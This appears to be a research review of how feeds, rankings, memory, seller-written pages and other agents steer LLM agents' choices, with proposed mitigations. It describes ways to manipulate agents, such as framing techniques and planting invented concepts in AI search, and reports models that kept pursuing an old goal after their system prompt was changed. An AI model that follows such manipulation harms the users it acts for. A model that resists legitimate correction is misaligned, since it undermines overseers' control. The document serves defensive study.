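An agent that stored everything did worse than one that stored nothing new, although the difference was negligible in intrusion detection. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting the records that the agent seldom retrieved. In the health task, this cut the memory from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing accuracy. Deleting records this way also makes those the retriever already favours more likely to survive.

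Deleting a bad record may not be enough. Wang and colleagues describe how an agent can act on a faulty lesson, then read the log of that action and draw the same lesson again. They found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this account, but did not show that the earlier lessons caused the later ones. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) inserted errors into the memories of two small models and traced two ways the errors persisted. Some stayed in memory, while others changed the questions that came next. Errors about plans were especially likely to change later questions. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing the loop from content to query.

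### The experiment that would test feeds

None of these drift studies manipulated a ranking. Arike et al., Menon et al. and Saebo et al. changed messages, histories and code comments, and Xiong et al. changed the memory's contents but not how it ranked them. Usman did vary a feed over ten screens, but the agent had no assigned goal that conflicted with the feed. The idea that a feed could cause goal drift is therefore an inference from the findings that selection changes decisions and that agents sometimes continue the behaviour in their history.

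To test this directly, researchers could give the council's agent the goal of saving lives and let it read for 100 steps from a pool of true documents that contain no instructions. Half the documents would be about road deaths and half about traffic flow. One group of agents would get a balanced feed. A second would get a feed with 70% traffic-flow documents throughout. A third would start at 70%, but each agent's feed would then adapt to what that agent opened and searched for.

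At steps 1, 25 and 100, the researchers would copy each agent and ask the copy to choose between two projects, one that clearly saves more lives and one that mainly speeds up traffic. Using a copy keeps the question out of the original agent's history. If $F$ is the share of copies that choose the traffic project, then

$$F_{\text{constant}}-F_{\text{balanced}}$$

is the effect of one-sided exposure, and

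$$F_{\text{adaptive}}-F_{\text{constant}}$$

is what feedback adds. Goal drift caused by the feed would make the first difference grow between step 1 and step 100. If the agents' searches shifted towards traffic but their choices didn't, the feed would have changed only their working priorities. Giving some copies the documents without the agent's earlier actions would show how much of any effect came from imitation.

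### When an agent should change course

An agent that never departs from its first goal isn't necessarily safer. In Menon and colleagues' emergency room scenario, for example, a perfect score meant putting every insured patient ahead of every uninsured one, while each waiting critical patient had a 20% chance of dying at every step. They warn that agents that resist drift may also lack *corrigibility*, the disposition to accept legitimate correction. They add that a deceptive agent could currently do less harm because agents struggle to hold to a goal over long contexts.

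The researchers also tested whether an agent would accept a new goal. After it had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its system prompt to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit, while Claude with reasoning and the GPT and Gemini models switched. Qwen had also inherited another agent's drift in the earlier test, and imitation of the history would explain both failures. GPT-5.1 passed both tests, so an agent can resist drift and still accept a new goal.

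More recent models still have trouble dropping old instructions. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users added, replaced and withdrew requirements during a conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of tasks when it received the final request directly, but only 18.4% when it had to work out the request from a conversation with many changes. The other seven models lost between 34 and 45 percentage points. Conversations of the same length without changes caused only a small loss, so length wasn't the main problem.

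*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that evaluators still have no accepted way to tell goal drift from legitimate adaptation. If the council's agent switches from junctions to cameras halfway through its work, its list of actions looks the same whether the council asked for the change, new crash data justified it, or the feed had filled with cameras.

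## Who shapes the ranking: sellers, platforms and other agents

The feed that the council's agent reads may have filled with posts about cameras because a camera maker published persuasive pages, the platform sold its top positions, or other agents upvoted the same posts that morning. None of these requires prompt injection or even a false statement.

| Who | What they can change | What they gain |
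|---|---|---|
| Sellers and publishers | The wording of their own pages, where they publish, their prices and what they pay for placement | Sales, readers and influence |
| Platforms | Which items an agent sees, their order and their labels | Commissions, advertising revenue and traffic to their own sites |
| Other agents | The votes, counts and posts that later agents see | Often nothing, because the influence is a side effect of their own tasks |

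Influence over ranking isn't always harmful. The maker of the best camera also wants agents to find its page, and a shop that ranks products badly can lose customers. The concern is how far each party can move an agent's choices away from what the agent's user would want.

### What a rewritten page can do

A seller can't rearrange a shop's results, but it writes its own product description. Allouah and colleagues used ACES, their mock shop, to test how much rewriting a description changes sales. Each buying agent first shopped 200 times in each of eight product categories, with the eight listings in a new random order each time. The researchers then picked one product at random from those that had sold, and gave a second model the page, the product's features and every product's market share. This seller model rewrote the description to appeal to the buying agent, and was told not to invent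 features or add irrelevant keywords. The buying agent then shopped another 200 times with the listings in the same positions as before.

Rewriting a product's listing raised its market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But the rewrite made no significant difference in 18 of the 24 combinations of product category and model, so a seller who tries this once will usually see little change. The other six combinations had gains of 9.0 to 23.6 points, which account for most of the average gains. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 tests, so most of these large gains are probably real.

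The experiment doesn't show whether buyers ended up worse off, since a new description may have told the agent something useful that the old one left out. The researchers also rewrote only one product's description at a time. Market shares add up to 100%, so if all eight sellers had rewritten theirs, many of the gains would have cancelled out.

Agents also read third-party comparison articles, whose writers choose what to emphasize. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud, ICML 2026) introduced FramingBench, a test that applies 19 influence techniques from communication and advertising research to such articles without changing the products' specifications, then measures whether a model ranks the products differently. All seven models tested, including GPT-5.4, changed their rankings. The strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases across ten kinds of consumer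 product.

That figure is for the most effective of 19 techniques, so an ordinary article would probably have less influence. Expecting a model to ignore everything except the specifications is also too strict, because a reviewer who has used ten supplements may have good reasons for preferring one. A cleaner test would state the same fact in two ways. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of eight models, includes such pairs, for example "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it".

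Wording can matter more than position. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), changing position lowered the accuracy of four models by at most 2.5 points. When models chose between academic papers, adding a prestigious affiliation lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 32.5%. A platform that randomizes the order of its results would therefore remove only part of publishers' influence.

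### The invented concept and the topics that failed

A persuasive page has no effect on an agent that never retrieves it. Southern (2026) reported in October, in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, that four English-language search tools had cited a concept researchers had made up. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which tested ten AI search tools, four mainly English and six mainly Chinese.

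The researchers wrote articles on three topics and published them through ordinary accounts on public websites. The topics were an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on a subject people already discussed online. Each article contained distinctive details so the researchers could recognize its content in an answer even without a citation. They then asked all ten tools the same questions every day for a week.

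| Topic | Tools that cited the articles | Answers citing them | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages count only answers a tool gave on or after the day it first cited the articles. Of all 1,004 answers that week, 17.5% cited the articles and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. None of the four English-language tools cited the invented product, and only Perplexity cited the opinion. DeepSeek cited nothing on any of the three topics.

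The success of the invented concept is less alarming than the headline suggests, because the questions named the concept and no other page on the web mentioned it, so a search tool had nothing better to find. The result shows that new text can reach an answer within days, but not that a publisher can make a tool raise a subject nobody asked about, which would be closer to agenda-setting, or that new pages can displace thousands of existing ones. The weak result for the opinion fits this explanation, although the three topics also differed in other ways.

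Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including foods, places and entertainment. One topic was never cited, and between three and eight tools cited each of the others. Over the week, 32.4% of the 2,100 answers contained a citation.

Where an article was published made a large difference. Each tool drew between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations from 20 websites, and many of the frequently cited sites accept posts from new accounts. In five matched comparisons, an article on a frequently cited site always showed up before a similar article elsewhere. Some tools also kept citing articles after the researchers had deleted them, so removing a misleading page doesn't immediately end its influence.

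Liu and colleagues found 13 companies advertising this kind of visibility, and paid one of them $14 to promote an invented research topic. One search tool cited the company's material within an hour of its publication. This was a single purchase, and the topic had no competition, so the result is weak evidence of how often such services work for real products.

### Why a platform might tilt its ranking

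Platforms have more control than sellers because they choose the whole list. A shop that earns advertising revenue can sell high positions, and the price depends on how buyers respond to them. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a page, a product in the bottom row sells to 10% of them, and the seller earns $5 per sale. The ACES estimates imply that a sponsored place in the top row would bring about 98 extra sales if the agents all ran on GPT-4.1, and about 8 if they all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The seller would therefore pay up to about $490 for the place in the first case and $40 in the second.

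If agents discount advertising as heavily as Gemini did, the platform loses revenue and has a reason to look for other ways to make money. Allouah and colleagues suggest that platforms could boost sales by optimizing product titles and images for sellers. More worryingly, a platform could award its endorsement badges for commercial reasons, since agents trust the badges and penalize products labelled as sponsored.

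Delegation may also make it harder for users to notice poor results. A person browsing a shop can see them and go elsewhere, but a user who asks an agent to buy toothpaste may never see the page. But an agent can check several shops in less time than a person needs for one, so a shop that hides its best offers would lose sales. Which effect is stronger will depend partly on whether developers let their agents compare shops.

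Some search tools already favour their owners' websites. Liu and colleagues found that Baidu's tool, Wenxin, took 24.4% of its citations from sites that Baidu owns, 13.7 times the share those sites received from other companies' tools. The share was 25.9% (13.5 times) for ByteDance's Doubao and 14.2% (6.3 times) for Tencent's Yuanbao. The companies may have tilted the rankings on purpose, but the same pattern could arise because a company can index its own sites faster and more completely than a rival can. In either case, an agent using these tools reads more from the owner's sites.

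### Two theories of markets with AI shoppers

Two papers from 2026 model where such incentives could lead. Both study simplified markets, so their results depend on their assumptions.

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform, six sellers of different quality and one shopping agent. The platform chooses how much sellers' bids count in its ranking, and whether to add badges and decoys. Sellers choose what to bid and how heavily to optimize their descriptions. The agent is a formula instead of a language model. It gives product $i$ the score

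$$U_i=\alpha q_i-\beta p_i+B_i$$

where $q_i$ is quality, $p_i$ is price, and $B_i$ adds points for a good position, a badge, a nearby decoy and an optimized description. A higher score makes a purchase more likely. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, repeating whatever has earned them the most. They never communicate.

The simulation measures consumer surplus, which is the quality of the purchased product minus its price.

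| Who adapts | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both adapt, consumers lose more than twice the 17.4% that the separate effects add up to. Affonso calls this *vertical tacit collusion*. It is vertical because a platform and its sellers are not competitors, and tacit because they reach the outcome without an agreement, which is usually the focus of competition law.

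In the simulation, sellers' persuasion helps consumers as long as the ranking reflects quality, because better sellers have higher profit margins and can afford more persuasion. The result could reverse in a market where poor products have the highest margins. Sellers' strategies were mildly helpful when bids made up 67% of the ranking or less, but cut consumer surplus by 69.2% when bids made up all of it. Affonso reports this as a sharp threshold, but the simulation tested nothing between 67% and 100%, so the harm could begin anywhere in that range and grow gradually.

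Position bias alone accounted for 29.4 points of the loss. That figure depends heavily on the size of the bias put into the formula, and Affonso assumed that position matters eight to ten times as much as differences in quality and price. This looks too high given the ACES data, where a rating advantage of about a quarter of a star was enough to offset being in the bottom row for all three agents.

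*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption about AI. In its model, the AI knows what each consumer wants and ranks products perfectly, while the consumers are biased. There are three products, of high, middle and low quality. A platform hosts two of them and earns commission only on those, but the AI can reach all three. The AI can work as an assistant, which recommends the best two and lets the consumer choose, or as an agent, which picks the best one itself.

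Consumers give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out in a comparison. This produces what the researchers call an alignment paradox, illustrated here with invented numbers. Before the assistant arrives, a consumer compares a product of quality 12 that costs 5 with one of quality 4 that costs 2. Quality stands out, so the consumer buys the better product and gains 12 − 5 = 7. The assistant then adds a product of quality 10 that costs 3.2, and competition lowers the price of the best product to 4.5. The assistant correctly recommends these two. They are close in quality, so the price difference stands out. If the consumer counts quality at half its value, the best product scores 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 and the middle one 5 − 3.2 = 1.8. The consumer buys the middle product and gains 10 − 3.2 = 6.8, which is less than before, even though the best product is still on the list and has become cheaper.

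An agent that made the choice itself would avoid this mistake. In the model, the platform never does better with an assistant than with an agent, and it prefers to host the high- and middle-quality products, whose sales bring in the most commission. But that arrangement can leave both the platform and consumers worse off than they were without AI, because sellers change their prices in response. Guo and colleagues don't let the platform bias the AI's ranking, so their model can't show how strong the incentive to do so would be. The model does show that an accurate ranking can lead to a worse purchase when a person makes the final comparison.

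### Agents that follow other agents

Many rankings count votes, downloads or recommendations, and agents increasingly supply these. A ranking can then become lopsided even if no seller or platform intends it.

In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were split among eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Showing these counts made the songs' success more unequal, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity.

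Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated this design with 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each recommendation raised the song's count by one before the next agent's turn. Every model supplied the agents for 17 worlds:

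| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order |
| Counts | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with recommendation counts |
| Counts and ordering | 8 | 720 | Titles in order of popularity, with recommendation counts |

There are 168,480 agents in all. An early lead can grow because each agent reads only four songs. If the first agent recommends three, the second sees three songs with a count of 1 and 45 with a count of 0. The first agent never opened 44 of those 45, so their zeros don't reflect their quality.

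### Two ways to measure a herd

The first measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows how far the recommendations in a world depart from those in the independent world. If $p_i$ is song $i$'s share of recommendations in the world and $q_i$ is its share in the independent world, then

$$D=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is 0 when the two sets of shares are the same. The researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count first, because a song with none in the independent world could otherwise make $D$ infinite. The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds that ran under the same conditions.

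Suppose there are only two songs, and each gets 50% of the recommendations in the independent world. If two other worlds both end with 80% for the first song, $D$ is 0.19 in each, and unpredictability is 0 because the worlds agree. If one of them instead ends with 80% for the second song, $D$ is still 0.19 in each, but unpredictability is 0.6. High divergence therefore means that visible counts changed the outcome, and high unpredictability means that the outcome depended on early accidents.

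Counts increased both measures for all 13 models. With counts alone, the models' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in the original experiment, and with both counts and ordering it was about four times. All 13 models were more unpredictable than people when the models saw only counts. When ordering was added, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people, while the models without extended reasoning were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people.

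The next table shows how well a song's share in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents each predicted its eventual share in the worlds with both counts and ordering. The researchers compared the share among the first 30 agents with the share among all later agents. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Population | Independent choices | First 30 agents or people |
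|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B, later agents almost exactly reproduced the ranking that the first 30 happened to create. The high figures for GPT-5 are less worrying because its first 30 agents largely shared the preferences of the independent ones, so both groups predict the final result well.

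### What ordering added

Ordering the songs by popularity increased divergence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, by an average of 65% across the other 12. It also increased unpredictability in every model except Gemini 3 Flash.

A simple preference for the top of a list probably doesn't explain this. When the order was random and agents saw no counts, most models picked titles about equally from all 48 positions, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini leaned somewhat towards the top. The agents may instead have taken a high rank as a further sign that a song was worth reading, as in agenda cueing. The prompt also told them the list was ordered by recommendations, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of this statement from the effect of the order itself. Hashemi and colleagues suggest a follow-up that puts the least popular songs first. Agents that favour the top would then pick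 unpopular songs, while agents that follow popularity would pick from further down.

### Why the comparison with people is rough

The human figures come from the 2006 data, and the two experiments differed. People listened to music, chose how many songs to sample and downloaded songs, whereas the agents read lyrics, sampled a fixed four songs and made recommendations. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents sample 12, divergence and unpredictability fell, though the differences between models remained. The original experiment with counts alone also showed the songs in a grid instead of a list.

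People preferred the top of a list much more strongly than most of the models did, which may have inflated the human figures in the condition with ordering. Hashemi and colleagues therefore think they more likely understated the difference between models and people than exaggerated it. They say only a new experiment with people, using the same songs and tasks, could settle the matter.

People also corrected themselves more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, downloads matched independent tastes better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and with ordering the average change was close to zero. A longer run might still have corrected the rankings.

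Stronger models tended to have lower divergence and unpredictability. With counts and ordering, a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and agent tasks, had a rank correlation of −0.85 with its divergence and −0.73 with its unpredictability relative to the independent world. Models with extended reasoning also diverged less, but they tended to be more capable, so the effect of reasoning can't be separated from that of general ability with only 13 models. Greater capability didn't guarantee that a model's herd would correct itself.

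Following the counts was partly reasonable, because an agent that had seen only titles could learn something from the recommendations of others who had read the lyrics. The prompt contained no instruction to ignore popularity, so the experiment shows a change in defaults, not a failure to follow instructions. But each agent also had favourite genres, and in the weaker models the early counts nearly overrode the tastes that the same agents showed when they chose alone. If the council's agent consulted a list of road safety measures that thousands of similar agents had upvoted, it could easily mistake their copying for independent agreement.

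### Agents on a real social site

Li and colleagues tested forum recommendations on ten weeks of real-world records from Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, covering about 175,000 agents and 6,200 forums. They trained eight recommendation methods on the first nine weeks, then counted how often a list of ten forums included at least one that an agent newly joined in the tenth week. A ninth method, which chose forums at random, almost never succeeded.

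Recommending the most popular forums succeeded for 4.4% of agents. Three methods based on which forums shared participants, or on the order in which agents joined them, did about equally well. Four methods that built a profile of each agent, or matched it with similar agents, succeeded for only 1.1% to 3.1%. They didn't outperform the popularity list even for agents with 100 or more posts and comments. Recommendations based on the agents' own descriptions of themselves succeeded for only 0.4%.

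All these success rates are low, partly because most agents had posted in very few forums. One of the methods has done about as poorly on sparse data about people's book purchases. When Li and colleagues weighted activity by the upvotes it had received, the popularity list's success rate more than doubled, to 9.4%, while one of the methods that profiles individual agents barely improved. Predictions stayed as accurate when the researchers left a gap of up to four weeks between the training data and the test, whereas people's tastes usually drift enough to make older data less useful.

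Agents that join popular, highly upvoted forums might be herding, as in the song experiment. They might also be choosing the better forums, or the ones the site displayed. Moltbook has no comparison group of agents that choose without seeing others' choices, so its data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

A feed that learns an agent's interests can narrow with each round, but only if its ranker can predict an individual agent's next interests, which proved difficult on Moltbook. Agents that keep long-term memories may become easier to profile. Today, a site trying to steer agents may have more success showing them all the same list of popular forums, which requires no knowledge of their interests.

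## Reducing the influence of rankings

An agent's developer can't stop sellers from rewriting their pages or platforms from selling top positions, but does control much of what happens between the search and the decision, including how many times the agent reads a list, where else it looks and what it knows about the user's priorities. Telling agents to ignore position had little effect in the shopping experiments, and the warning in Usman's experiments had little effect either. Other remedies can work better if they fit the cause of the problem.

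| What went wrong for the council | What can help | What can't |
|---|---|---|
| The best report came fourth of five, and the agent made little use of it | Reading the list in several orders | Another search that returns the same list |
| The best report never reached the agent | More varied retrieval, a separate search, a notice of what is missing | Any reordering of the five |
| Nobody said how to weigh speed against certainty | Criteria set in advance, or a question to the council | Reordering or searching again |

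### Reading the list in several orders

A developer should first check whether order matters. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) gives a test for models that rerank passages. Shuffle the $K$ passages many times, and count how often the passage in input position $p$ ends up in the model's top $k$. If position has no effect, the share is

$$E_k(p)=\frac{k}{K}$$

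for every position. With twenty passages and a top five, that is 25%.

The remedy that takes the least computation is a fixed neutral order, such as alphabetical or by date. The ranker no longer sets the order, and no extra model calls are needed. However, the model still favours the same positions, so whatever comes first in the alphabet gains the advantage, and a seller can rename a product to get it. A single random shuffle prevents that and is fair over thousands of purchases, but a council that asks once gets only one order, which still favours some options over others. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) estimated how much each piece of evidence contributed to a model's answer after shuffling. In one test with four pieces, the one in first position still accounted for 59% of the total with Llama 3.1-8B and 55% with gpt-oss-20b.

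To cancel the bias within one decision, the harness has to show the model the list more than once. Suppose a shop page has eight products that are identical except that one is rated 0.1 higher. Allouah and colleagues estimate that, for GPT-4.1, this adds 0.83 points to the better product's score. If that product is at the bottom right, the agent buys it 9% of the time and buys the ordinary product at the top left 35% of the time. The harness could rotate the products between showings so that each occupies every position once.

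| Position of the better product | Chance that the agent buys it |
|---|---|
| Top left | 58% |
| Bottom left | 26% |
| Each of the other three top positions | 24–25% |
| Each of the other three bottom positions | 9% |
| Average over all eight | 23% |

No other product averages more than 12%, so the better one has the highest average. A full rotation takes eight calls instead of one, and even eight may be too few, because the better product would get about 1.8 votes on average and another product could easily get two by chance. Five full rotations, or 40 calls, would give the better product about nine votes on average, against fewer than five for any other product.

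Rotation takes far fewer runs than trying all 40,320 possible orders, but it keeps the same products next to each other, so it doesn't cancel the effect of a product's neighbours. Voting also fails if the model always picks the product in its favoured position, because every product then gets one vote. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the first of two product pages.

When the output is a whole ranking, a program can combine the results in another way. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, had models rank the same list in 20 random orders. They then looked for the ranking $\sigma$ that disagreed least with the 20 outputs $\hat\sigma_i$:

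$$\bar\sigma=\arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{20} d(\hat\sigma_i,\sigma)$$

Here $d$ is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. When GPT-4 sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value, the correlation between its ranking and the correct order rose from 0.835 to 0.896. The much weaker Mistral-7B improved from 0.347 to 0.529. Five runs gave about two-thirds of the improvement that twenty did. But RankVicuna, whose training had already made it less sensitive to order, gained little in two passage-ranking tests and did slightly worse in two others.

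The method works because a model makes different mistakes when the items are in different orders. If it makes the same mistake in every order, twenty calls won't correct it.

In a harder task, most of the inconsistency remained after combining orders. *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026) had a model pick the best of several candidate database queries and measured how often its choice stayed the same when the starting order changed. The figure was 19.0% with a single reading and 23.0% when the method combined shuffles of the whole list. Group-based shuffling with a tie-break raised it to 33.2%. The share of choices that were both consistent and correct rose from 11.5% to 22.6%.

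Each order of the options normally needs its own model call. *Hearing the Order* (2025) rotates the options and takes a majority vote, which improves the scores of models that answer questions about audio. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation by processing the orders in a batch. It also proposes light fine-tuning that reduces selection bias in a single pass, which suits an agent that makes hundreds of decisions per task.

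### Changing how the model reads

Developers who can access a model's internals can try to remove the bias at its source. One method is attention calibration, which Hsieh and colleagues used to subtract the attention that depends on a passage's position. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) tested this on a reranker that scores passages by the attention they receive. Without calibration, rankings from different input orders had a Kendall's tau of at most 0.285, meaning that at most about 64% of pairs kept their order. Calibration roughly doubled tau, but it remained far below 1, the score of a reranker unaffected by input order.

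Changing the positional encoding alone isn't enough either, because the causal mask also contributes to the bias, as *RoToR* (2025) notes. In principle, a developer could address both by having the model process each passage separately and giving every passage the same position numbers. The attention formula would then add up the same terms regardless of the order of the passages. But the model couldn't use one passage to interpret another until it began its answer, which matters if one passage corrects another.

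Someone who uses a model through an API usually can't make these changes but can often let it reason for longer. In multiple-choice exams, Li and colleagues compared direct answers with answers given after the prompt "Let's think step by step". With the prompt, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions of the correct option fell from 8.1 to 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4 and from 12.1 to 2.7 for Qwen3-235B. It stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

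They also examined 65 questions, each with twenty documents, that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered better with extended reasoning. Without it, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of these cases and had missed the most relevant document in 28%. Extended reasoning seems to help partly because the model compares documents more carefully. It takes more time and computation, and DeepSeek-V4's exam score fell slightly when it reasoned at length. Higher reasoning effort also weakened position effects among shopping agents, but it didn't stop models from solving the wrong mathematics problem in a long context.

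### Finding what the ranker left out

In some tasks, a search that misses the right item is a bigger problem than the order of its results. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) asked five models to name the file that needed changing to fix a software problem. Sorting the candidates by keyword put the right file first in about 70% of tasks, up from 50%. Accuracy changed by less than three percentage points in either direction, and no model's change was significant. The models had been instructed to ignore order, and every list they saw contained the right file. The simple search that produced the candidates had missed the right file in 221 of the full set of 500 tasks, where reordering could not have helped.

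The same limit applies to the council's five passages. Let $S$ be the set of passages and $f(\pi(S))$ the agent's recommendation, written as a number, when it reads them in order $\pi$. Averaging over all 120 orders gives

$$\bar f(S)=\frac{1}{120}\sum_{\pi}f(\pi(S)),$$

which depends only on $S$. If the sixth passage is a decisive study of junctions, the average is the same as if nobody had written it.

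Diversified retrieval changes $S$ itself. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) reviews several methods, the oldest of which is maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It picks passages one at a time, and subtracts points from those that resemble a passage it has already picked:

$$\text{MMR}(d)=\lambda\,\text{sim}(q,d)-(1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\text{sim}(d,s)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $S$ is the set of passages picked so far, and $\lambda$ is the weight of relevance. Suppose MMR has picked one camera passage and $\lambda$ is 0.7. A second camera passage has a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.95 to the first, so it scores 0.33. A junction passage has a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.30, so it scores 0.47 and MMR picks it next. A newer method, DF-RAG, uses language models to choose how much diversity each query needs.

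MMR can vary the topics in a set of results without varying the opinions. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) points out that MMR measures distance in meaning, and opposing opinions on one subject can lie close together. For example, "Cameras cut deaths on this road" and "cameras did not cut deaths on this road" share most of their words, so MMR may discard the second as a repeat.

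Asking the model for varied answers doesn't reliably solve this. In *DIVERGE* (2026), some combinations of ordinary retrieval and prompts for diversity produced answers that were more varied but clearly worse. A system that organized both its retrieval and writing around different viewpoints achieved a better trade-off between diversity and quality across two datasets and four models.

A second search helps most when it fails in different cases from the first. If each of two searches misses the junction study half the time and their misses are independent, both miss it only a quarter of the time. A second search that only rewords the query for the same ranker will tend to miss the same things as the first. Pairing a vector search with a word-matching search, or searching another collection, makes shared misses less likely. Usman recommends such independent routes to evidence but didn't test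 them.

Agents may not look further unless the harness makes them. In the logs of software that connects coding agents to outside services, Petrova and colleagues found no case of an agent requesting the second page of a result too long to show in full. That finding comes from one product, and GPT-5 searched repeatedly in the BrowseComp-Plus tests, so whether agents look further depends on the task and the tools.

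### Saying what is missing

A search tool can also alert the agent when it leaves out results, but many don't. Zhao and colleagues had a model examine the source code of 418 lookup tools. Among the general-purpose tools that limit their results, about two in five didn't indicate that more existed. One tool for the payment company Stripe drops a field in which Stripe reports whether there are more records.

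Showing the total number of matches alongside search results can prompt an agent to look for records that aren't displayed, especially when it reasons more. When a search displayed one matching record but reported a total of two, gpt-oss-120b opened the second in under 10% of runs at low reasoning effort and over 90% at high effort. At high effort, it took an irreversible action in under 5% of runs with two matches and nearly all runs with one match.

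A fixed notice that other records may match is less useful, because it appears whether or not they exist. It made the newest Claude and GPT models hold back in more than 85% of runs even when there was only one record. For the council, "not shown: 115 passages on cameras and 80 on junctions" would be more informative than "results may be incomplete".

Showing an agent every result can also cause harm. In the retail test with two customers with the same name, a lookup that returned both accounts cut unflagged changes to the wrong account from about 9% of conversations to 1%, but agents revealed the other customer's data in 30% to 39% of conversations.

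### Deciding what counts as balance

Suppose the developer can choose how the harness fills the five places. Of the 200 passages, 120 concern cameras and 80 concern junctions, so a proportional sample has three on cameras and two on junctions. But a camera maker could shift that sample toward cameras by publishing another hundred pages. Equal space for each measure would remove that incentive, but it would give a poorly supported measure as much room as a well-supported one. Choosing the strongest studies would avoid both problems, but someone would have to define strength. All three rules leave out any measure, such as lower speed limits, that the first search did not cover.

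The right rule depends on the question. If the council wants to know what residents think of cameras, the passages should reflect how many residents hold each view and how strongly. If it wants to know how many deaths cameras prevent, the number of people on each side is poor evidence. An even split also doesn't return a model to the answer it would have given without documents, as Usman's balanced dossiers showed. A developer has to choose a rule, but can write it down so that the council can object to it.

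### Settling priorities in advance

Some choices remain open even when the agent has all the evidence. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tested models on financial questions that left out a necessary detail, such as which of two versions of a fund, Regular or Direct, the investor held. Grok 4.7 called Regular "the standard plan" in 8 of 10 answers when Regular was listed first and in none when it was listed second. Three other models favoured Direct in either order. Shuffling the versions would reveal that Grok was guessing, but it wouldn't help with the other three models, whose answers are right only if the investor holds the Direct version.

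The remedy is to settle the criteria before the agent sees any list. The council might ask for the most lives saved per euro within three years and prefer measures tested in at least two cities. The agent then scores every option on those criteria. The best support comes from Li and colleagues' tests of written plans, in which naming a priority beforehand almost eliminated the effect of list order. But those plans named a record to read, so the tests don't show that general criteria work as well.

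Setting a priority in advance can also backfire. When the agents carried out whole tasks, success rates with a plan ranged from 19.4 percentage points lower to 8.3 points higher than without one. These extremes came from only 12 AgentDojo tasks, so the figures are rough. Still, criteria written before a search may omit something important that the search reveals. An agent should be able to propose changing them and explain why, but it shouldn't quietly adopt whatever criterion favors the top result.

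In a long run, the harness can restate the goal. *Drift No More?* (2025) did this at the fourth and seventh turns of conversations. It found that drift levelled off instead of growing without limit, and that reminders could shift the level. A simple equation shows how this can happen. If each turn adds an amount $n$ of drift and the model corrects a fraction $c$ of what has built up, then

$$D_{t+1}=(1-c)D_t+n,$$

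and drift settles at $n/c$. With $n=0.1$ and $c=0.2$, the level is 0.5. A reminder at every turn that doubled $c$ would halve it.

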